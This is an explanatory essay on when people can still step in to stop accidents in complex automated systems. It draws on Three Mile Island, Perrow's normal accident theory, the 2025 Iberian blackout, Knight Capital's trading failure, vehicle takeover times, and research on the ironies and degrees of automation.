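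Frederick was following his training. The water level in the pressurizer was rising fast, and the operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely. Without steam in the tank, they would find the pressure hard to control and might damage the system. A high level also normally meant the reactor had plenty of water.

With the relief valve open, the pressurizer level no longer showed how much water was in the reactor circuit. The falling pressure made water in the reactor boil. Steam takes up more room than water, so it pushed water up into the pressurizer. The gauge correctly showed a nearly full tank while the core was losing its cooling water. The operators drained water from the circuit to bring the level down.

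Falling pressure was a clue that the level was misleading. Perrow explains why people may not use such a clue. They adopt a tentative explanation to guide their first actions, and if the first results fit it, they forget that it was tentative. Evidence against it then seems mysterious to them, rather than a sign that the explanation is wrong.

Understanding was missing in four of the eight missed chances in the table, and a clear signal was missing in two. None failed because the operators lacked authority, and the control room had working means to stop the leak and add water. Time was not especially short either, since the first evidence of ruptured fuel rods came at about 6:00, nearly two hours after the relief valve stuck. Three Mile Island is therefore better evidence for the effects of interactive complexity than of tight coupling, although events in the first few minutes moved fast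 enough to push the operators into an early diagnosis.

The plant's complexity also produced several independent signs of the leak, from a hot pipe to shaking pumps. Someone with the wrong explanation of the problem could find a separate reason for each sign, so the signs added far fewer usable opportunities to intervene than an analyst would get by counting each one.

### The newcomer who saw the problem

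According to *Accidents, Normal*, the insight of a new arrival about two hours into the accident kept the whole core from melting. The testimony is less clear about who deserves the credit. Leland Rogers, the representative of the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, recalled asking during a conference call shortly after 6:00 whether anyone had shut the backup valve. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, and that the crew did so because they could think of nothing else to do.

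The first two accounts support the idea that newcomers can help because they have not committed to an explanation. But George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, had arrived at about 4:45 and did not solve the problem. He noticed immediately that a high pressurizer level with low pressure was very unusual, and later said he had never seen it before. The people already in the control room also found it very unusual. A newcomer is useful only if he or she also thinks of the right question, so newcomers are a poor safeguard.

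The operators closed the valve two hours and 22 minutes after the leak began. More than a third of the reactor circuit's water had escaped in the first 100 minutes. They did not restore a strong, lasting flow of water until 8:26, and the core probably was not covered again until about 10:30. Over half the core melted, but the containment building held.

### Bad training or a bad system?

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island attributed the accident to human, institutional and mechanical failures. It found that the plant's staff made mistakes that turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious one. It also found that failed equipment had helped mislead them and that their training had left them unprepared.

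Perrow argues that investigators tend to blame operators because training them better is much cheaper than redesigning the plant. He notes that the operators at Three Mile Island did what they had been trained to do. The designers had not foreseen that steam in the reactor could make the instruments misleading.

If the commission is right, better training can turn nominal opportunities into usable ones. Perrow would accept that training could do this for this accident, but he expects the next accident to involve a combination of failures that nobody has trained for.

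The accident's history gives the commission's side some support. *Accidents, Normal* counts four interacting failures and notes that three had happened before. The most relevant precedent was at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, the pressurizer level rose, and operators cut the emergency injection. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed the backup valve in time. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues that the same event at full power might uncover the core, but the company did not pass clear instructions to other plants before the Three Mile Island accident.

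So someone had understood this interaction more than a year in advance, and only the people in the control room found it unexpected. In Perrow's ideal system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong, but his leading example does not fit that description well. He concedes that the people running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but argues that one would eventually have happened even if they had.

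### Alarm floods

The Three Mile Island operators received about 100 alarms in the first few minutes. Craig Faust, the operator who later opened the feedwater valves, said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave no useful information.

Engineers usually justify alarms one at a time, and each may be worth having. But in an interconnected plant, one fault can push dozens of temperature, pressure and level readings past their alarm limits, so the alarms go off together when operators are busiest.

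The explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales on 24 July 1994 followed a flood of this kind. A lightning storm had started a fire and disturbed several parts of the refinery. One vessel's outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing in and could not get out. Some of it eventually spilled into the pipes leading to the flare, where a corroded pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

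HSE found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. The control system displayed 87% of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, so the priorities barely helped them decide which to read first.

Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to read and interpret an alarm. Two operators could then get through 44 alarms in 11 minutes. If only one of the 275 alarms would lead them to the blocked vessel, and they pick alarms at random, they have a 16% chance of reaching it in time. If there were only 40 alarms, they could read them all. Real operators don't pick at random, but they can't choose well if nearly every alarm has the same priority.

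The final 11 minutes came at the end of a disturbance that had lasted about five hours. With clearer displays, the operators might have found the closed valve much earlier. In both accidents, operators had a misleading indication of a valve's position and too many alarms, which suggests that accurately displaying a few important valves may be more useful than adding many alarms.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

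The law of requisite variety, from cybernetics (the study of control and communication), sets a limit on what any operator can achieve. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, published it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" means the number of possible states or actions.

Suppose there are *D* possible disturbances and an operator has *R* possible responses. The operator sees the disturbance and then chooses one response. Suppose also that any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The number of different outcomes, *O*, then cannot be lower than *D* divided by *R*:

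*O* ≥ *D* / *R*

Each response can turn only one disturbance into a given outcome, so four responses can turn at most four disturbances into that outcome. Twelve disturbances therefore lead to at least three different outcomes.

For example, suppose a clock hand should point to 12, but a disturbance may leave it at any of the 12 hours. The operator can move it forward by zero, one, two or three hours, so they can bring it to 12 only from 9, 10, 11 or 12. The other eight disturbances leave the hand in the wrong place, and the operator can at best limit it to two wrong positions, such as 4 and 8.

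The operator must also be able to tell the disturbances apart. Suppose a display shows only whether the hand is between 1 and 6 or between 7 and 12. The operator must then choose one movement for each half of the clock. The best choice leaves nine possible outcomes instead of three, and the hand reaches 12 from only one of the 12 starting positions. The operator can still make all four movements but no longer knows when to use each one. The operators at Three Mile Island were in a similar position, with a working backup valve and no clear indication that they needed it.

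This limit doesn't apply if one response gives the same good outcome for many disturbances. A button that returns the clock hand to 12 from anywhere handles all 12 disturbances. An emergency stop works this way when the stopped system is safe, which is why designers of complex machines value it so highly. A reactor's automatic shutdown is only a partial reset, because the core keeps producing heat.

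An operator can still manage a system with many parts if each fault has its own repair that works whatever state the other parts are in. Ten components that may each be working or broken can be in 1,024 different combinations, but ten such repairs are enough to handle them all. The task becomes harder when the right response to one fault depends on which others are present. At Three Mile Island, reducing the injection would have been a reasonable response to a rising level if the relief valve had been shut, but it was disastrous with the valve open. Ashby's law therefore supports Perrow's distinction between a system with many parts and a system whose parts interact in obscure ways.

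### Accidents and designs that fall outside the theory

Perrow does not blame complexity for every disaster. *Accidents, Normal* holds that Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. It calls accidents caused by such preventable failures "component failure accidents" and says they are vastly more common than system accidents.

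The theory therefore explains only a small share of missed opportunities for override. Perrow attributes component failure accidents partly to commercial pressure, which also causes more small failures that might interact.

He also doesn't think technology always becomes more dangerous in this respect. Almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or more loosely coupled, as the jet engine and air traffic control did. If so, engineers can sometimes restore opportunities for override without giving up the technology.

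The start of the year 2000 was an unplanned test of how tightly the world's systems were coupled. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and people feared that their failures would spread. Programmers repaired many of these programs in advance. Some cash machines, credit card systems, traffic lights and numerous power plants still had failures, but these stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that separate systems were less tightly connected than many people had thought, and that his theory applies best to a single system, such as one plant or one aircraft.

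He also suggested that dense connections may sometimes add opportunities for override by giving people alternative routes around a failure, including some that no engineer planned. The year 2000 date change is only moderate evidence for this, since people had spent years preparing for it and were watching for trouble.

### Statistical tests

Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) is one of the few attempts to test normal accident theory quantitatively. Refineries suit such a test because they share many hazards but differ in design.

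*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, by mine safety researcher John Sammarco, summarises a version of Wolf's refinery research dated 2000. Wolf described each refinery as a network of processing units, pipes and the points where they connect. He used the number of each, along with knowledge of the refining process, to calculate an index of complexity that represented the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

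This result fits Perrow's theory, but it may not rule out a simpler explanation. A refinery with more pipes has more places where a leak can start. If each pipe has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, a refinery with 100 pipes will average one leak a year and one with 200 will average two, even if no fault ever interacts with another. A stronger test would compare releases per pipe or per unit and separate single failures from unexpected combinations of failures.

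Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between the availability of resources and accidental releases (p = 0.01). If there were no relationship, a result at least this strong would occur about one time in a hundred. The p-value does not measure the size of the effect.

Wolf connects resources with coupling. A refinery may be tightly coupled because its process requires it, or because managers have cut budgets until there is little slack. Managers can therefore reduce opportunities for human override by cutting spare time and staff, even if the equipment stays the same. But well-funded refineries may also differ from others in age, maintenance or management, so a relationship between resources and releases doesn't show that coupling caused the releases.

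Neither result shows whether staff at complex refineries had fewer chances to stop an accident. A release is recorded the same way whether operators misunderstood a fault for two hours or a pipe burst without warning.

Sammarco came closer to measuring what people could see and understand. In his experiment, 32 people operated a simulated computer system that controlled lights. Each did three sets of tasks on a more complex version and on a simpler one. Half started with the complex version and half with the simpler one, which helped to separate the effect of complexity from that of practice. The participants then rated the system on scales from 1 to 5.

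Participants found the more complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Sammarco had also calculated 15 measures of complexity from diagrams of how the system's variables depended on one another. One measure counted the independent paths through a diagram. Four variables in a single line have one path, while four variables with more connections can have five. Five of the 15 measures were related to the participants' ratings.

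The experiment supports the first part of Perrow's argument, that complexity makes a system harder to understand, but does not test the rest. Participants followed written instructions in a simulated lighting system, so nobody had to diagnose a dangerous fault under pressure. Their ratings also may not match how well they would have done.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics say that no evidence could count against normal accident theory. If a complex system has an accident, supporters can say the theory predicted it. If it has none, they can say that such accidents are rare or that the system must be less tightly coupled than it looked. If investigators find negligence, supporters can say the accident was not a system accident.

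Perrow recognised part of this problem. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he may have inferred how complex and coupled some industries were from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" in his scheme, and wrote that researchers would have to test it on other systems with more rigorous definitions. Sammarco cites a similar criticism by Andrew Hopkins, that the concepts are ill-defined and lack criteria for measuring them.

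Leveson and colleagues also argue that the accident record contradicts Perrow's classification. He rates nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He rates mining lower on both properties, but it has always been dangerous. They add that he rates whole industries, although two plants in the same industry may have very different designs.

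The point about whole industries is convincing, but the accident rates are a weaker objection. Perrow's theory concerns accidents caused by unexpected interactions, and he says that mines mostly have preventable component failures, which is compatible with a high death rate in mining. Leveson and colleagues also cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous kinds of manufacturing that Perrow rated as simple and loosely coupled, but his chart lists chemical plants separately from most manufacturing, among the complex and tightly coupled systems.

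Perrow's theory makes two claims, and the first is easier to test. It is that complex, tightly coupled systems have more system accidents than comparable systems that are simpler or more loosely coupled. Researchers can test this if they measure complexity and coupling before they look at the accidents, and define a system accident before they read the reports. Wolf's comparison of refineries was a step toward such a test. If complex refineries had no more system accidents than simple ones of the same size and with the same hazards, that would be evidence against the theory.

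The second claim is that a system accident is inevitable in the long run. No record of safe operation can refute this, because the accident may not have happened yet. The claim also means little in practice without a rate. If each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year, 500 plants have an 86% chance of at least one in 40 years. If each plant's annual chance is one in a million, the figure falls to 2%. An accident is "inevitable" in both cases, but a government might reasonably accept the second risk and reject the first.

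Short records make such rates hard to estimate. Perrow notes that the nuclear industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience at the time of Three Mile Island, but fewer than 35 with reactors of that size. Even if each large reactor had a 1% chance of a serious accident per year, there would be about a 70% chance of seeing none in 35 reactor-years. The large reactors' good record before March 1979 was therefore weak evidence that operators could handle whatever went wrong.

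## Is there still time to act?

At Three Mile Island, the operators had more than two hours to close the backup valve but did not realize they needed to. In other accidents, engineers can understand why a dam is failing but have no way to stop it. People can run out of time in a simple system and have plenty in a complex one, so the speed of an accident needs to be considered separately from the system's complexity.

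### The parts of the time margin

The time margin, which was minus three minutes for the solvent tank, has this formula:

*M* = *T* − (*n* + *d* + *c* + *a*)

*T* is the time available before harm becomes unavoidable. The terms in brackets are the times people need to notice the problem, diagnose it, choose a response and act.

Interactive complexity mostly lengthens *d*, while tight coupling shortens *T*. Requiring a manager's permission adds to *c*, and placing a valve on the far side of the site adds to *a*. An engineer who cannot simplify a plant may therefore still be able to give its operators enough time.

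If a system is safe when stopped, a person can stop it before diagnosing it, so *d* drops out of the sum. The staff of Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had this option in 2012, but the operators of the Spanish electricity grid did not in 2025.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed 49 experts to investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

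Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, and devices called shunt reactors absorb it. Many power stations in Spain were absorbing it too, so the voltage rose when they disconnected. Power stations disconnect automatically when their voltage gets too high, so each disconnection could cause another.

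| Time | What happened | Time left before the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | The voltage began to vary significantly. | 2 hours 3 minutes |
| 12:03 | The first large oscillation began. | 30 minutes |
| 12:19 | A second large oscillation began. | 14 minutes |
| 12:22 | The oscillation faded and the voltage began to rise. | 11 minutes |
| 12:32:00 | The voltage began to rise quickly. | 84 seconds |
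| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation. | 27 seconds |
| 12:33:16 | Power stations near Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 MW. | 8 seconds |
| 12:33:17 | Stations in several provinces began to disconnect, removing another 928 MW. | 7 seconds |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid. | 5 seconds |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish system collapsed. | None |

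In the two oscillations, power swung back and forth across the network. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, reports in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that its staff responded by connecting more high-voltage lines and reducing exports to France and Portugal. They also disconnected shunt reactors, because the oscillations had lowered the voltage.

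*Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) estimates that the response raised the damping of the second oscillation from near zero to about 4%, enough to make it die away. But each measure also raised the voltage, which moved the grid closer to a different danger. The extra lines produced reactive power, the lower exports left lines more lightly loaded, and fewer reactors remained to absorb the surplus reactive power.

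### The last moment for human action

At 12:22 the operators began reconnecting reactors, which helped steady the voltage for about ten minutes. At 12:32 they had about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity in service. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the oscillations had subsided by then, and the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts (kV). The Spanish limit was 435 kV.

Then large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose. ENTSO-E's panel concluded that the operators could not have connected the remaining shunt reactors in time because manual switching took too long. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage.

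Operators could therefore no longer prevent the blackout after about 12:32. The exact second depends on how long an operator needs to switch a reactor, but the opportunity almost certainly ended before operators had a clear sign of danger. When the first large disconnection came near Granada 57 seconds later, the voltage on the main network there was still only about 418 kV. The excessive voltage was probably inside the power stations' own networks, which grid operators do not generally monitor.

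The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for just 16 seconds, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report. The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds.

### Could the operators have acted earlier?

After the second oscillation, Red Eléctrica decided to start a gas-fired power station in the south that could help control the voltage. The station needed 90 minutes to start, and Red Eléctrica scheduled it for 14:00. To have it running by the 12:32 deadline, Red Eléctrica would have had to order it by 11:02. An order at 12:22 would have been 80 minutes too late, and one at the start of the first oscillation, at 12:03, would have been 61 minutes too late. If the operators had reacted to the voltage changes at 10:30, they would have had 32 minutes to notice,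 diagnose and decide.

The parties disagree about whether anyone should have seen the danger by then. Red Eléctrica says that nothing significant happened before noon and that there were no signs from which to predict what followed. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, points out in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that high voltage had disconnected some large customers at around 10:30. It argues that grid operators elsewhere would typically have responded by starting fast generators, usually hydroelectric ones, to give themselves more room for error.

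Both accounts come from interested parties. Red Eléctrica partly blames power stations that did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. Iberdrola and Endesa, which have power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review. The panel found fault with the power stations' performance, the rules and the manual switching, which supports part of each side's case.

One gas-fired station might not have been enough. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) used a simulation to estimate how much generation the grid could lose before the voltage ran out of control. At one southern substation the limit was 1,268 MW, less than the 2,010 MW lost in the three groups of disconnections in the table. Running five gas-fired units in the south, the number that ran there two days later, would have raised the limit to 2,758 MW. Reversing the changes operators made to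 lines and reactors between 12:00 and 12:30 would have raised it to 2,964 MW, but might also have brought back the oscillations. Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned this research too.

The operators may also have doubted their authority. In recorded calls that EPRI reviewed, they mentioned a shortage of voltage-controlling generation in the south and said the market's merit order, which ranks power stations by price, was an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether they believed they could ignore that order in an emergency.

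The operators also had little time to check their own actions. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning that affected the voltage. In one ten-minute period, the operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. Computer programs that look for dangerous grid conditions typically run every five to 15 minutes, so even with a program running every five minutes, the operators would have taken about 12 actions between runs. EPRI could not establish which programs Red Eléctrica had or how they performed.

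Having more opportunities to intervene therefore did not give the operators more control, because they had to take each action before they could see the full effects of the previous one.

The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, during which 35 devices that control reactive power switched automatically and helped prevent a collapse. But automation helps only if its designers prepared it for the right problem. In April 2025, Spain's automatic defences disconnected customers when the grid's frequency fell. This is a standard remedy for a power shortage, but in this case it raised the voltage further.

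### Knight Capital

Unlike the grid operators, the staff at Knight Capital could have stopped their system safely. On 1 August 2012, Knight's software traded shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, software that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

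Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the market until a counter showed the whole order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on eight servers, and reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, where the setting still started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

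A check by a second technician could have revealed the installation mistake days before it did any harm, but Knight did not require one. Staff had another chance to catch it on the morning of 1 August, when an internal system sent them 97 emails, starting at 8:01 a.m., containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so they had 89 minutes to find the fault before it lost Knight any money. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

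When the market opened, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in one account. Finding the cause was harder, because the account combined trades from several sources and the program that displayed the firm's positions fell behind when trading was heavy. The program also did not show the limits that staff were supposed to enforce.

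While the technicians looked for the cause, Knight stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Going back to the previous version is a common response when new software fails, but here the previous version still contained Power Peg, so those seven servers began sending faulty orders too.

The technicians could have avoided this mistake by disconnecting first. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting would have cost money, since customers' real orders would have gone unfilled, but the delay cost far more. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so if they had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $400 million.

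After a certain point, nobody could have prevented the Spanish blackout, whereas at Knight every minute brought more losses and another chance to limit them. A single time margin describes an accident like Knight's poorly, because an override that comes too late to prevent the first loss can still prevent most of the rest.

An automatic limit could have acted faster than any person. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held the unwanted shares, but had not linked it to anything that could stop the trading. The firm's unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, reaching about $6.65 billion. A working limit might have stopped the faulty orders within seconds and given the technicians time to diagnose the fault without losing more money. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

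### Drivers taking back control

Some cars can drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies. The averages it draws on range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 91 metres in the average time, 23 in the shortest and 660 in the longest. Individual drivers' times vary even more, because these figures are averages.

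The review also describes data from four carmakers covering 1,143 takeovers, with average times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Carmakers often use trained test drivers who are watching for trouble, so ordinary drivers may be slower.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that takeover time depends strongly on conditions. Drivers usually respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are absorbed in another task. The time people need therefore depends partly on the time they think they have, so an analyst cannot just subtract an average response time from every deadline.

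A fast takeover may also be a poor one. A driver can grip the wheel within two seconds without knowing whether the next lane is clear. According to earlier findings cited in the 2026 study, drivers' mental load and understanding of the situation affect how well they take over. The study also reports that drivers often step in without a request from the car. They then have to notice the problem themselves, and there is no obvious starting point for measuring their response time.

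United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems normally give the driver at least ten seconds after a request to take over before the car starts stopping automatically. A group that needs 2.72 seconds on average has about 7.3 seconds to spare, but one that needs an average of 19.79 seconds is about 9.8 seconds short. The automatic stop protects the second group because a stationary car is usually safer than a moving one with nobody in control, although stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous.

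### Reactors that need no immediate help

Nuclear engineers handle short deadlines by not relying on people early in an accident. Britain's nuclear regulator expects automatic systems to deal with any fault that develops within about 30 minutes. Germany also uses a 30-minute rule, and an American industry standard, ANS-58.8, sets criteria for how soon designers may count on an operator's action.

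These rules limit what a designer can assume, but they do not prevent operators from acting sooner. More time does not help if they begin by disabling a working safeguard. At Three Mile Island, an operator cut the automatic emergency cooling within the first five minutes.

The AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse, extends the period without human help to 72 hours for the accidents that its safety case covers. It does this with passive cooling, which relies on gravity, evaporation and natural circulation instead of powered pumps:

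1. Valves open using stored energy, such as batteries or compressed air.
2. Water flows by gravity from tanks inside the steel containment vessel and cools the core.
3. The water boils, and the steam condenses on the inside of the vessel's wall and runs back down.
4. Water from a tank on the roof wets the outside of the vessel and carries the heat away into the air.

Operators of an AP1000 have to supply more water after three days. If they took as long to stop a leak as the Three Mile Island crew did, they would still have more than 69 hours left.

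The AP1000 also has fewer pumps and valves than earlier reactors of its type, so its designers gained time while removing some complexity. However, the 72-hour figure is based on calculations and tests, and passive cooling can fail if a valve is in the wrong position. The oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had a passive cooler. After the earthquake of March 2011, the operators switched it on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. It was off when the tsunami cut their power. They could no longer tell from the control room whether it was working, and they did not restart it in time to save the core.

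### Pauses in stock markets

Stock exchanges can use automation to give people time to act, because trading can usually stop without physical danger. Under circuit-breaker rules that the SEC made permanent in 2022, American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These 15-minute halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The 7% halt was triggered on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic.

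A separate rule covers individual shares. If a share's price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

In both cases a computer triggers the stop, which gives people time to find out what is wrong. But a market-wide halt probably would not have helped Knight, because the firm was buying some shares and selling others, and so had little effect on the overall index.

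Even a short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in an important stock index future for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Few people can diagnose a market crash in five seconds, so the pause probably helped mainly by interrupting automatic selling while new buyers' orders came in.

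Pausing trading in one security can also make others harder to price. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders found it harder to value a fund when some of the shares it owned had stopped trading, which made the funds' prices less reliable.

China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% market fall and an early close after a 7% fall. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors had a reason to sell before the market shut. On 7 January, trading ended for the day less than half an hour after it began. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, on its fourth day.

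## Does automation leave people able to step in?

A trading halt gives people time to find out what went wrong, but they can use that time only if they know the system well enough. People who normally leave the work to a machine may gradually forget how to do it. This concern is more than 40 years old, but researchers still disagree about how much it applies to skilled operators of real plants.

### Bainbridge's ironies

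In the classic account, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced an automatic control system is, the more its human operators may matter. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. This leaves operators with the tasks that designers could not automate, and with watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

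Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. Suppose five operators at the solvent depot used to fill 200 tanks a year by hand, or 40 each. The depot then installs a system that fills every tank and fails on one in 500. It will fail about once every two and a half years, so each operator can expect to take over about once every 12 and a half years.

Bainbridge notes that an experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may become a beginner again. If the plant then behaves oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault or their own clumsy control. People usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal, but long monitoring may have weakened their skills.

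Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who controlled plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation gets no such preparation. Automation can therefore reduce the time margin by lengthening diagnosis, even if every alarm and valve works.

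Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, its operators can't check those decisions in detail and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

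Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In February 1985, one of the four engines on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot held the aircraft nearly level against the uneven thrust until it no longer could. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet (9 kilometres) before the crew regained control. American investigators concluded that the captain had relied too much on the autopilot and had not watched the instruments that showed the growing roll.

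Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when stopping the process is simple and cheap. Otherwise, operators could control the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. Simulators can't cover faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

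*Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports a complaint from a pilots' safety forum that the industry expected crews to handle malfunctions by flying manually, but normally required them to use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing.

Bainbridge's argument explains why people might lose the ability to step in, but not how much of it they lose or whether they lose less with a little automation than with a lot. Testing that requires a way to compare amounts of automation.

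### Degrees of automation

In the scheme by Parasuraman and colleagues, a machine can do more or less of each kind of work, from sensing and analysing to deciding and acting. When deciding what to do, for example, it might:

- offer a person several options
- recommend one and wait for approval
- go ahead unless the person vetoes it
- go ahead without asking.

Automation increases when a machine does more of one kind of work or takes on a later kind. A program that closes the tank's valve unless the operator objects is more automated than one that only predicts when the tank will be full. But the scheme cannot rank every pair of systems, such as one that does all of the analysis and another that does a little of the analysis and a little of the deciding.

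In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that scales of automation levels are much use for complex equipment. They cite an FAA working group's finding that several airlines had written policies around a fixed sequence of levels and then abandoned it. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which do not form a single sequence.

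### What 18 experiments found

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing the hypothesis that more automation makes performance better while the machine works and worse when it fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people did, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 would mean that every step up in automation brought a better score, and −1 would mean that every step up brought a worse one.

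| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

These results support the predicted trade-off but don't show its size, because a correlation between rankings is the same whether a failure makes people one second slower or one minute slower.

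The loss was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The researchers suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is happening, so they recommend keeping operators involved in decisions wherever a failure would be serious. At the depot, this would favour a program that predicts when the tank will be full over one that also decides when to stop the delivery.

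The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than it appears from the figure of −0.90. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after the automation broke down, and both found a strong decline.

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the few experiments with military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots, and found little sign of the trade-off. But the ranking method counts any difference that is not statistically significant as a tie. Experiments with professionals are often small, so they can be counted as ties because they had too few participants to detect an effect.

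### A test with nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room used a computerised system that helped them carry out procedures. The system had four degrees of automation, ranging from none to high.

The scenarios resembled the start of the Three Mile Island accident. While a crew was testing the plant's pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. A later disturbance involved the same system, and the crew needed to close a backup valve to stop the loss of coolant. Some crews found this solution quickly, some found it late, and some never did.

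More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at dealing with the stuck valve. The predicted drop in their workload did not occur either, and their measured situation awareness rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex plants.

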